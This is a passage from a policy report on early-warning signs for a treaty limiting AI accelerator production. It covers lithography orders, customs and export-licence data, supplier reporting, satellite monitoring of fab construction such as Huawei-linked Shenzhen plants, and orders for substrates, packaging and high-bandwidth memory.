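ASML stopped publishing quarterly bookings after its figures for late 2025, which counted only orders for which it had accepted written authorisation. Sterling reported that the company found the number too "lumpy" and blamed it for swings in its share price. Bookings had jumped from €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to €7.1 billion in the fourth, probably because of when TSMC placed its orders. heise online's *Lithography systems* noted in spring 2026 that ASML no longer reported bookings, and ASML's July results give sales and the number of machines sold but no bookings or backlog.

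ASML instead gives its planned output of machines, sales forecasts based on its talks with chipmakers, and general remarks, such as that order intake "remained extremely strong". JPMorgan specialists quoted by MarketWatch found the October results "somewhat light on information".

Losing the bookings figures probably does only modest harm to a warning system. The figures never named the buyers, so they could show a boom but not whether one state was ordering more than its industry needed. They also combined orders for machines with very different uses. According to heise online, memory makers now bring in most of ASML's revenue, so many of its orders have nothing to do with processors, though some of the memory ends up in accelerators.

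Customs statistics give more detail about countries. Most trading states publish monthly imports and exports by type of goods and partner country, usually within weeks. Almost all EUV machines are exported from the Netherlands, so they should appear in these statistics. The average price per machine also helps to distinguish expensive immersion models from simpler ones. But a machine is recorded only when it crosses a border, which may be more than a year after it was ordered. Domestic sales, such as those from an American toolmaker to an American fab, are not recorded.

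Export licence applications can reveal a purchase sooner, because the seller must apply before shipping the machine. IAPS explains that US rules can require a licence because of the machine, the buyer or the intended use, and can cover machines made abroad with American technology. Officials learn from the application who will receive the machine and what it will be used for, but only if the declarations are honest. IAPS describes how Huawei used networks of affiliated companies to get around the controls on buyers. US officials also need permission from the Chinese authorities to check a machine in China. Governments rarely publish individual applications, so other states would depend on the licensing government to share them.

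SEMI, the equipment industry's trade association, publishes equipment sales by region. Because these figures combine many suppliers, they are harder to distort by moving orders from one supplier to another. But they count machines when suppliers bill for them and do not identify the buyers. There is no public record of who has ordered which machines.

### China's purchases in 2023 and 2024

China's recent purchases are a good test case. The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019, so Chinese chipmakers have relied on DUV. The United States expanded its controls in October 2022, and in January 2023 it reportedly reached an informal agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict some lithography machines. Fedasiuk and Torres say Dutch controls did not fully cover advanced immersion machines until September 2024, which gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile.

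China's monthly customs data showed lithography imports from the Netherlands rising steeply in the second half of 2023, so outsiders could see the buying while it was going on. But at ASML's usual delivery times, a machine that arrived in November 2023 would have been ordered 6 to 18 months earlier, between May 2022 and May 2023.

In 2024, Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion DUV sales. ASML shipped 129 of these machines worldwide, from which Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China received close to 90. ASML did not foresee how long the buying would last, and wrote in its annual report for 2025 that its DUV business in China was stronger than it had anticipated. Outside analysts should not expect to predict this demand better than the company that takes the orders.

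Observers could not tell from the trade data what the machines were for. Chinese firms had an obvious reason to buy early because they expected tighter controls. They could use the same immersion machines to make car and appliance chips or, with repeated exposures, AI processors. Observers knew the second use was possible because SMIC had sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machine. Fedasiuk and Torres, who are campaigning for stricter controls, argue that the purchases have given China the means to make accelerators in large numbers.

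Later events fit a slow build-up better than an imminent surge. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, but most used stockpiled processors that TSMC had made before sanctions took effect. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processors. By the rough estimate above, about 11 immersion machines could print that many in a year, and China bought about 90 in 2024 alone. Low yields, memory and packaging are therefore more likely to limit production than a lack of these machines. IAPS expects China's AI chip production in 2026 to be only 1–2% of that of US companies.

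China's 2023 imports of chipmaking machines were a sign that it could one day make many accelerators, but a prediction of a surge within a year would have been wrong in 2023 and again in 2024.

A treaty could also prompt stockpiling. If governments spent two years negotiating a cap on accelerators, chipmakers would have that time to buy machines before the limits took effect. The purchases would be legal and have an innocent explanation, but they would leave some states with the idle capacity for a fast surge later.

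### Duplicate orders in a shortage

Shortages make orders a less reliable sign of future production. A chipmaker that needs 100 machines but expects to receive only 70% of what it requests has a reason to request 143. If supply catches up, it can cancel or postpone the extra 43. To an outsider, the inflated request looks like a plan for a larger expansion than the chipmaker intends.

ASML's monopoly limits one form of duplicate ordering, since nobody can place the same EUV order with a rival. Buyers of etching and deposition tools can order the same capacity twice, because several firms sell similar tools. Orders can also be duplicated when two chipmakers hope to make the same generation of Nvidia processors. Both may order machines for the work, although only one will get the work. ASML lists cancellations, delays and "push outs" (orders that customers postpone) among the risks to its business.

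It is hard to say how much of the 2026 demand is of this kind. Customers can express interest in machines for 2030 with little commitment, so that interest is weak evidence. An accepted written order is stronger evidence, but even that can be a poor guide to production if the buyer has nowhere to put the machine.

An observer could avoid nearly all these false alarms by waiting until the machine ships, but that would use up most of the warning time. According to the table above, the first accelerators appear 20 to 38 months after an EUV machine is ordered, but only 8 to 11 months after it ships. It would be better for inspectors to ask the buyer a few quick questions once the order is placed. They could ask which building the machine will go into, whether the buyer has ordered the matching etching tools, and which products the machine will make. A firm with a duplicate order would struggle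 to answer but could cancel at little cost. If it kept the order and still could not answer, suspicion would be reasonable.

### How suppliers could report to inspectors

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires approval for every equipment sale, so inspectors would learn of lawful purchases in advance. To find unlawful ones, they would also need reports from suppliers to compare with what buyers declared.

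Keeping a record of each lithography machine looks practical because there are few of them. ASML plans to make about 195 standard EUV and immersion DUV machines in 2026, and about 330 in 2028 if its hoped-for expansion goes ahead. ASML would notify inspectors within, say, 30 days of accepting an order, giving the buyer, site, model and planned delivery date. It would report again when the machine left the factory, when it passed its acceptance tests, and whenever the buyer resold or moved it. Inspectors could visit the fab and check the serial number. They would also need to know about cancelled orders, to discount duplicates, and about upgrades, which raise output without adding machines.

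Service visits could provide further signs after that. Fedasiuk and Torres say that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own engineers, who would notice if a machine had been moved. Suppliers can also learn how heavily customers are using their machines. ASML attributes part of its growth in service sales in 2025 to heavier use by some customers. A treaty that required suppliers to report such changes could expose a surge in production on existing machines. A state could prevent this by sending the engineers home, but other governments would notice, and its machines would gradually become less reliable.

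Chipmakers would object that the reports exposed their plans to competitors. Inspectors could keep the records secret and publish only national totals, perhaps a few months late. Etching and deposition tools would take more work to track, since fabs buy them in far larger numbers from more suppliers. Inspectors might need to track only the models that the most advanced processes require.

The larger gaps are in machines that suppliers do not control. China already has several hundred immersion machines, and inspectors would have to find and register these before new reports would be much use. ASML itself sold 27 used lithography systems in 2025, but it might never hear of a private sale between two chipmakers. A state with its own toolmakers could order them not to report. IAPS judges that China has so far matched foreign equipment only in simpler work such as packaging and testing, but China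 is trying to replace the whole supply chain and has a prototype EUV machine.

Reporting would work best against a state that still had to buy machines from abroad. The first sign could then come when a machine is ordered instead of when it arrives, which is at least a year earlier for EUV and six months earlier for DUV. The supplier's home government would have to enforce the reporting, and for EUV that is the Dutch government. A treaty between only the United States and China would therefore leave out the Netherlands, the country whose records matter most.

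## Fab construction seen by satellite

A new fab is hard to hide, unlike an order for chipmaking machines. It needs a large plot, its own water and gas plants, and about two years of building work, so satellites get hundreds of chances to photograph it. The images are good evidence that someone is building a fab and of roughly when it could open, but much weaker evidence of what it will make.

### What satellites can resolve

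An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and the revisit rate is how often a satellite or fleet passes over the same place. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites cover nearly all land about every five days at 10 metres, and anyone can download the images free. Planet Labs, a US company, photographs most land almost daily at 3 to 4 metres. The sharpest commercial satellites, such as those of Maxar (now Vantor) and Airbus, reach about 30 centimetres and can return to a site daily, but mostly photograph places that a customer has asked for. Cloud blocks optical satellites, so an analyst can lose weeks of images in southern China or Taiwan. Radar works through cloud, but its images are harder to read.

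A fab building 200 metres long and 100 wide covers 20 by 10 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, enough to show that a large building is under construction. A container truck covers about four pixels by one at 3-metre resolution and about 40 by eight at 30 centimetres, so an analyst could tell it from a tanker truck only in the sharpest images.

The table follows an imaginary project that starts processing wafers in month 25. The months are rough estimates.

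| Stage | Months | What the image shows | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | 0–3 | Bare, levelled soil | 10 m, every week or two |
| Foundations | 3–8 | Pits, cranes, concrete, rows of piles | 3 m for the pit, 50 cm for the piles; every few weeks |
| Cleanroom building | 8–12 | A steel frame, then one very large roof | 3 m, monthly |
| Gas and water plant | 10–18 | Tanks, tall gas columns, basins, cooling towers | 30–50 cm, monthly |
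| Substation | 10–16 | Transformers and new power lines | 30–50 cm, monthly |
| Machine deliveries | From 18 | Trucks and crates at the loading docks | 30 cm, daily or more often |

A warehouse or a car plant can look much like a fab until the roof is on, but the gas and water plant distinguishes a fab. Fabs use large amounts of very pure nitrogen, often from a neighbouring plant whose columns cast long shadows. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day, which needs treatment before and after use. An analyst with only images might therefore be confident by about month 12 to 15 that the site is a fab.

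Machine deliveries are the hardest stage to observe by satellite. VerWey quotes ASML as saying that one EUV machine fills 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes. But a truck can unload in an hour, and a satellite that passes once a day will usually miss it. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) point out in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that the buyer can also send machines to a warehouse first and move them later. Customs records and supplier reports are better evidence at this stage.

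### Permits, power and heat

CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains that a proposed US fab has to pass state, local and federal reviews before construction starts. Air-pollution permits have been the main cause of delay, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. The applications can appear before there is any construction to photograph, and they often describe the chemicals, exhaust equipment and size of the plant, none of which is easy to determine from a satellite image.

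Permit applications are a poor guide to timing, however. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits* lists three US projects where reviews and local protests had held up all construction in 2025: Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona, Micron's memory fab in New York and SK Hynix's HBM plant in Indiana. An estimate of two years from the announcement would have been wrong for all three. A government preparing to break a treaty could also exempt its own fab from public review.

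The power connection gives some idea of a fab's scale. According to VerWey, a leading fab uses as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, which is about 60 megawatts on average if the homes are American. A substation of that size is easy to see in imagery with 50-centimetre resolution, but many other factories need one too. It is stronger evidence of a fab when the gas columns and water plant are also visible.

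Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists thermal images among the ways to find unauthorised chip factories and data centres, though its detailed case is about data centres. Free thermal images from the US Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 metres, so they can show that an industrial site is warm but not always which building. HotSat-1, a British satellite, mapped heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres but failed in December 2023 after six months in orbit. Much of a fab's heat also leaves as water vapour from cooling towers, which barely warms the roof. Heat is a late sign too, because it would first appear when the cleanroom's air system started up, a few months before the first wafers.

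### How long construction takes

VerWey measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production for 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days, or about 22 months. Japan had the shortest times, and Southeast Asia had the longest, averaging 26 months. US times rose from 22 months in the 1990s to 30 in the 2010s, while Chinese times fell slightly after 2010.

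| Place | Average, 1990–2020 (months) | Average, 2010–2020 (months) | A later or more advanced fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 | – | TSMC's Kumamoto fab: about 32 months |
| South Korea | 20 | – | SK Hynix's M15X memory fab: about 18 months to an open cleanroom |
| Taiwan | 21 | 21 | TSMC's Fab 18: about 27 months |
| China | 23 | 22 | – |
| United States | 24 (all the Americas) | 30 | TSMC's first Arizona fab: about 43 months |

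The averages are probably too short for a modern accelerator fab. They cover many small and simple plants, and they leave out permitting. They also include only fabs that had started production by December 2020, which excludes projects that stalled or were cancelled. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, notes that TSMC's Arizona fab was delayed by a year, and Intel's Ohio fab from 2025 to the end of 2026. Intel has since delayed the Ohio fab again, to 2030 or 2031.

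On the other hand, the averages exclude extensions to existing plants, which TSMC and Samsung often build. An extension might be faster to build because it can share the existing plant's water, gas and power.

Once the building is finished, engineers still have to install and tune hundreds of machines. TSMC opened its Kumamoto building in February 2024 and began volume production ten months later. In Arizona the gap between the first machines and volume production was close to two years, partly because TSMC was short of skilled installers. Reaching full output then takes perhaps another year.

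### The warning left at each stage

The hypothetical project processes its first wafers in month 25 and produces its first accelerators in month 30. If it makes 50,000 a month from then on, by month 36 the state has 300,000, the number used in the earlier examples. Suppose governments need six months to accept what they have seen.

| Observers notice the site at | Months to the first accelerators | Months to 300,000 | Warning time (months) |
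|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing (month 0) | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Roofing (month 12) | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Machine deliveries (month 18) | 12 | 18 | 12 |

At the American construction pace of the 2010s, the figures in the top row would be about five months higher. A steady, year-long climb to full output would add six months to each warning time.

The 30 months of warning in the top row would be hard to get in practice, because few governments would accuse a rival of breaking a treaty on the evidence of cleared land alone. A government that wasn't convinced until machines arrived would gain no warning time from the clearing having been noticed 18 months earlier.

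Early images are still worth keeping. If a supplier reports a suspicious machine order, an analyst can go back through the archive, find the building and date its foundations within a week or two. One small team could watch all the known sites. VerWey's sample averages about 21 new fabs a year worldwide, so if each takes two years to build, about 40 would be under construction at any time (more in a boom). Finding an undeclared site is much harder because an analyst has to search a whole country for large new roofs and then rule out the warehouses.

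### The Huawei-linked sites in Shenzhen

The best public test of the method is a group of Shenzhen chip plants linked to Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend accelerators. Construction of three of them, in the Guanlan district, began in 2022. That year Bloomberg reported that Huawei was backing a fourth Shenzhen chipmaker, Pengxinwei (PXW), and published a Maxar photograph of PXW's site before construction. HotHardware's *Huawei May Have A Bold Clever Plan* reproduces the photograph.

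In 2023 the US chip industry's trade association warned of a network of five Huawei-linked fabs, but it expected them to make modest products. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* lists the expected products as image sensors and radio chips at PXW, memory for cars and consumer gadgets at SwaySure, and 28- and 40-nanometre processors, several generations behind the best, at Pensun.

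In May 2025, the Financial Times compared Planet Labs satellite images of Guanlan from 2022 and April 2025. According to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper's sources said that Huawei ran one of three plants there, SwaySure ran another, and SiCarrier, a maker of chipmaking machines, ran the third. Huawei's plant would make 7-nanometre processors for phones and accelerators, the sources said. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* says that builders finished the SwaySure and SiCarrier plants in 2024, about two years after they started.

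The photographs showed that the three plants went up quickly and in the same distinctive style, which hints at a common owner, but they could not have shown who ran each plant. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* attributes the claim about Huawei to people who knew the sites and to reporters' visits nearby. The newspaper may still have named the wrong plant. Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* cites sources who thought that the supposed Huawei fab was probably SwaySure's. It also cites a South Korean outlet's satellite analysis that attributed three fabs to SwaySure, one of them reportedly using only Chinese machines from SiCarrier.

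Official records support the link to Huawei, but not the details of production. In December 2024, five months before the Financial Times story, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) put SwaySure, SiCarrier and Pensun (under an older name) on a trade blacklist. The Bureau found a "significant risk" that they would contribute to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips in China. According to Sinocities' *China's chip cities*, China's company registry names a Shenzhen city investment fund as SiCarrier's sole owner, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases.

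It is still unclear whether the new plants make accelerators in quantity. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that a fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Huawei denied planning its own fabs. In May 2026, SMIC was manufacturing Huawei's latest accelerator, the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

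As a test of treaty monitoring, this went badly. Planet Labs photographed Guanlan throughout, but it took about two and a half years for a government to act publicly against the firms and about three for the images to appear in newspapers. If the first fab started on schedule at the end of 2025, it did so about a year after the blacklisting and seven months after the newspaper story. Intelligence agencies may well have known sooner. But almost all the delay came from working out who was building and for what purpose, so sharper images would not have shortened it much.

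A similar case may now be starting. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* that Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government plan a new memory fab in Shenzhen. it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* gives a planned capacity of 140,000 wafers a month, without independent confirmation. VerWey found that Chinese fabs of at least 100,000 wafers a month took an average of 655 days from the start of construction to production. If construction began in January 2027, production would start in about October 2028 at that pace, and anyone could check the progress on free satellite images.

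### Fabs that never opened

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, would have looked like a serious threat in satellite images. It was founded in 2017 with plans to spend about 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) on making 14-nanometre and then 7-nanometre chips. It hired a former head of research at TSMC as its chief executive and put a roof on its main fab building. In December 2019 it held a ceremony to mark the arrival of an ASML lithography machine. A month later it pledged the machine, reportedly still unused, to a bank as security for a loan. In July 2020 the district government said the project was short of money and might stall. Early in 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to leave, without having made a chip for sale.

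An observer who applied the two-year rule to HSMC's construction start in 2018 would have expected production in 2020, and the machine delivery would have seemed to confirm this. The construction and delivery were real, but production did not follow because HSMC never had the money to fill the building with machines.

Repeated satellite images would have corrected the mistake eventually. On a stalled site, the cranes stop moving, the piles of material stay the same and the workers' cars disappear. It takes a few months of images to rule out a holiday or a dispute with a contractor, so the false alarm would have lasted until perhaps the middle of 2020. Ground photographs and court records of unpaid bills would have corrected it sooner.

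Financially sound companies leave fabs empty too. Intel finished the building for its Fab 42 in Arizona in about 2013, left it without machines because demand was too low, and decided to complete the fab only in 2017. Production began in 2020. Intel later made a policy of constructing some buildings before it had customers for them, because the building is the slow part of a new fab but accounts for only 20–40% of the cost, by VerWey's estimate.

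An empty fab still matters to a warning system, because a state that lawfully finished the building and left it empty could later use it for a surge. If the state had the machines, it could produce its first accelerators in 12 months instead of 30, as the bottom row of the table above shows. Analysts should keep a list of such buildings and watch each one for new gas tanks, transformers and crates.

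### What a roof hides

Memory fabs, accelerator fabs and fabs for car chips all have large flat roofs and similar gas and water plants. A satellite image cannot show whether the lithography machines inside are EUV or DUV, or how many of the chips work. The equipment inside data centres is also hard to identify from images alone. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) needed company documents as well as images to determine what kind of servers a site held.

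The size of a fab's roof sets a loose upper limit on its output. TSMC designed the first three phases of its Fab 18 in Tainan to process over a million wafers a year in 160,000 square metres of cleanroom, or about six wafers a year per square metre. By the earlier rough estimate of 40 working processors per wafer, 50,000 single-processor accelerators a month would need 15,000 wafers a year and about 2,400 square metres, or 1.5% of that cleanroom. A real production line would need somewhat more space, since it must have at least one of every kind of machine. But a surge of this size could still fit in a small part of an existing fab without changing the roof.

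Satellite images don't show how many wafers a fab processes, so analysts need other sources for output figures. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, for instance, estimates that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and will reach 80,000 in 2027.

Satellite images can sometimes reveal a connection between buildings. Patel and colleagues found a bridge between two SMIC fabs, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The United States had blacklisted one fab, which worked on advanced chips, but the other could still import many foreign machines because it officially made only older types. They also found firms that were not blacklisted building next to firms that were, such as Pengjin across the street from PXW. They conclude that neighbours like these share machines, which is plausible, but the images prove only that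 sharing would be easy.

A state that converts an existing fab skips the stages that satellite images show best. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is a recent example. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*, which carries a Reuters report of March 2026, says that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali began research on 7-nanometre chips in 2025 inside an existing plant, Fab 6, with help from Huawei and SiCarrier. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says that the plan was to make several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that the Chinese accelerator designer Biren intended to use the line.

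Several thousand wafers a month is a small fraction of TSMC's 1.3 million, but it could still yield many processors. If the figure is 3,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large processors, and only 20% of the processors work, the output is 36,000 a month, or 300,000 in a little over eight months. They would be slower than H100s, so the total in H100-equivalents would be lower. Even so, a new source of accelerators large enough to matter could appear in under two years without any land clearing, foundations or roof. The public learned of this case from people who spoke to Reuters.

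Converting an existing building may leave small traces outside, such as an extra transformer, new exhaust pipes on the roof or a larger chemical store. An analyst who already suspected the building and had older images to compare could find these at 30-centimetre resolution, but would rarely find them by searching without a specific building in mind.

### Confirming that a fab stays shut

Some proposals would stop the production of new accelerators, and satellite monitoring would then have to confirm an absence of activity. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate both monitoring for new fabs and verifiably shutting down existing ones as highly ready, meaning that they see no technological hurdles. They think rival states could verify a halt in production "with ease". For shutdowns, they suggest satellite images, electricity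 monitoring and similar methods.

The rating seems about right for new fabs on open ground, such as Guanlan and HSMC, which were easy to see. It seems too generous for existing fabs, at least if the evidence has to come mainly from images.

The owner of an idle fab will normally keep its air filters, pumps and cooling running, because dust and damp ruin the machines. These systems use very roughly half of a working fab's electricity, so a fab on standby would still have steam over its cooling towers, a warm roof and some cars outside. If it secretly ran a tenth of its machines, its power use would rise by perhaps a tenth of the other half, or 5% of normal consumption. No thermal satellite could reliably distinguish that from the effect of a change in the weather, but a meter at the substation might detect it, if inspectors were allowed to install one.

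Cutting a fab's power completely would be easier to verify, because the steam would stop, the roof would cool to the temperature of neighbouring roofs, and deliveries of nitrogen and chemicals would end. It would also slow cheating, since a fab that had stood without power for a year would probably take many months to restart. VerWey reports that when the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs stayed closed for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost over $270 million. Archived thermal images of those fabs might show how well satellites can recognise a real shutdown.

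A treaty could go further and require owners to remove something large that is visible to satellites and slow to replace. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Moscow could count them by satellite. For a fab, the obvious candidates are the main transformers and the cooling towers. Large transformers can take two years or more to replace, and images from a satellite with 50-centimetre resolution would show new ones arriving. Owners would object, since the machines inside the fab might be worth billions and would decay without clean, dry air. They might accept the removal if they could keep a power line big enough for the air system but too small for production, with a meter that inspectors could read.

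## Orders for substrates, packaging and high-bandwidth memory

A fab can make almost any kind of chip, so its construction is weak evidence of a surge in AI accelerator production. Large orders for substrates, advanced packaging and HBM are stronger evidence because a state would have fewer innocent reasons to place them. However, it would place them later than orders for buildings or lithography machines, often in the last year before it produces its first accelerators.

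Of the three, HBM has the fewest uses outside AI accelerators. It takes so much silicon per gigabyte that hardly anyone buys it unless they need its speed, and most of those buyers make AI accelerators, though some scientific computers and networking chips use it too. CoWoS-type packaging is almost as specific to AI accelerators. Large substrates are less so, because server CPUs and network switches also use them. Chiang (2026) reports in *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* that the Japanese substrate maker Ibiden is investing another ¥151 billion in capacity for both AI servers and CPUs.

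Under a cap, a large HBM order could be strong evidence of a surge, since there would be no AI boom to explain it. If an order with no declared accelerators to put the memory in were 50 times as likely in a surge as in ordinary business, it would raise an observer's estimate of the chance of a surge from 2% to about 51%, compared with 17% for the packaging order in the earlier example.

The table gives rough times from each kind of order to the first finished accelerators, assuming that the supplier has spare capacity or that the state can give the order priority over other customers' orders.

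| Order | Until the order is ready to use | Then until the first accelerators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging line in an existing building | 9–13 months | 2 months | 11–15 months |
| Machines for stacking HBM | 5–9 months | 3–4 months | 8–13 months |
| HBM from existing lines | 5–7 months | 2 months | 7–9 months |
| Substrates from existing lines | 3–4 months | 1–2 months | 4–6 months |

### Substrates, film and glass cloth

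A substrate maker starts with a stiff core of resin and woven glass, then builds up layers of insulating film and copper wiring on both sides. An accelerator's substrate is several times as wide as a phone chip's, and even slight warping can break its connections. Makers therefore need glass cloth that barely expands when heated.

The main makers of large substrates are Ibiden in Japan; Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan; and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. Ibiden may hold more than half of the market for high-performance substrates, according to a Nikkei report cited in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates*.

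Their materials come from even fewer firms. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has over 95% of the market for the film, while China can meet less than 5% of its own needs, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). Ajinomoto's order book would therefore be a good place to look for signs of a Chinese expansion, at least until Chinese films are good enough to replace its own. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, is a leading supplier of the low-expansion cloth. It plans to raise capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level, but only by fiscal 2029, according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

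Industry observers disagree about which input is in shortest supply. Wu (2026), in *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, thinks the bottleneck is moving to equipment. *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), from the newsletter Second Order by TKN, reports that substrate makers worry more about materials, especially glass cloth. A monitoring system would do well to track both equipment and materials, since a state could stockpile whichever one was left out.

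Recent expansion plans show how long new substrate capacity takes:

| Project | Announced | Planned start | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Gama plant | April 2021 | Within 2023 | 20–32 months |
| Ibiden, mostly existing plants | February 2026 | In stages from fiscal 2027 | 14 months or more |
| Kinsus, capacity for Nvidia | November 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 8–13 months |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sejong and Busan | November 2026 | Full mass production from 2029 | 26 months or more |
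| Ibiden, Ono plant | November 2026 | Fiscal year from April 2030 | 40–52 months |

The first row comes from Ibiden's *Announcement of capital on investment plan for IC packaging substrate* (2021). The second comes from japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026), which puts the three-year cost at about ¥500 billion. Morningstar's *Ibiden Shares Jump on Over $1 Billion Chip-Packaging Investment Plan* (2026) gives the date for Ono. A desperate government could probably beat some of these planned schedules, but they suggest that substrate production would take longer to expand than packaging if a surge were large enough to need new buildings.

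A smaller surge would need only a larger share of existing production lines, but customers have already claimed most of that capacity. Wang (2026), in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*, reports that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have locked in capacity through 2028 and want suppliers to start planning for 2029 and 2030.

Some buyers now help pay for their suppliers' factories. In October 2026 Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics agreed to co-invest undisclosed amounts in dedicated substrate lines. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) reports that Nvidia should be taking a "significant portion" of the supplier's total capacity by 2028. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* (Nam, 2026) reports that the companies extended the deal a month later to cover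 more substrates, possible further funding and the small capacitors that steady an accelerator's power supply.

These deals at first help observers by showing years ahead which company wants more substrates. Later they can hide a surge, because a government with power over a company that has reserved capacity would not need to place a new order. Lithography machines ordered years in advance can hide a surge in the same way. A government without such a company would have to find a buyer that suppliers don't know and that is willing to prepay for several years of substrates, and suppliers would remember such an order.

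### Packaging lines and their machines

Chen reported that in mid-2026 makers of packaging equipment were quoting delivery times of seven to nine months. Installing the machines and proving that the line works might take another two to four months. A packager that already had a clean room would then have a new line nine to 13 months after ordering the equipment. Having to build a clean room might add a year.

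A packaging line for 50,000 accelerators a month would not have to be large. A CoWoS wafer has room for about 16 packages the size of Nvidia's Blackwell, so the line would need about 3,100 wafers a month, or 3% of the capacity Epoch AI expects TSMC to have at the end of 2026. TSMC could free that much by slightly delaying one customer's order, but a state with no packaging industry would have to buy a whole line, including machines it had never bought before.

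Packaging has become a less severe bottleneck since 2023. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes SemiAnalysis as calling CoWoS packaging capacity "tight but easing" because memory and processor wafers are now scarcer. Limited packaging capacity still led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million accelerators to three million. Their forecast is a useful precedent for a warning system because they used packaging capacity to estimate output before Google had made the accelerators.

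Bonding machines are among the most informative purchases. One type presses memory chips together into HBM stacks, and another places processors and finished stacks on the interposer. South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor and Hanwha Semitech make the first type, and ASMPT of Singapore and Besi of the Netherlands are important suppliers of packaging bonders. A company that orders dozens of HBM bonders almost certainly plans to make HBM, but some orders replace worn-out or obsolete machines or prepare for a new generation of stacks.

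Sales of test machines are weaker evidence because the machines can test many kinds of processor, though they give a fair idea of how fast the whole industry is growing. In July 2026 Advantest raised its forecast of operating profit growth for the year from 26% to 70%, when analysts expected 42% on average (Chiang, 2026, *Advantest lifts fiscal 2026 forecast as AI chip test demand surges*). Since analysts who follow the industry can be that far off, an observer looking for a hidden surge should not treat an unexpected rise in tester sales as suspicious.

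### HBM contracts in late 2026

Making HBM takes roughly five to seven months. The manufacturer spends three to four months processing memory wafers, then thins the chips, bonds eight to 16 of them into a stack and tests it. Even if the manufacturer bonds each layer of a 12-layer stack correctly 99% of the time, about 11% of the stacks fail.

Memory therefore takes longer to make than the processor. A state with idle lines needs five months to make its first accelerators if it already has HBM or has some on the way. If it had to order the HBM on the day it decided on a surge, L would be about eight months, and the warning time in the bottom row of the earlier table would rise from three months to six.

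Buyers usually settle HBM supply a year ahead. Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed prices and volumes for all of its 2026 HBM. SK Hynix had done the same for 2027 by late October 2026, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, a Korean account of the company's earnings call. A newcomer who wanted a large amount in 2027 would have to take it from another buyer, who would probably complain.

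In addition to these yearly deals, SK Hynix has signed longer agreements with 14 large customers, normally for five years. The agreements set a price range and include deposits to make sure customers buy. SK Hynix had signed about ten by July, according to 박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*.

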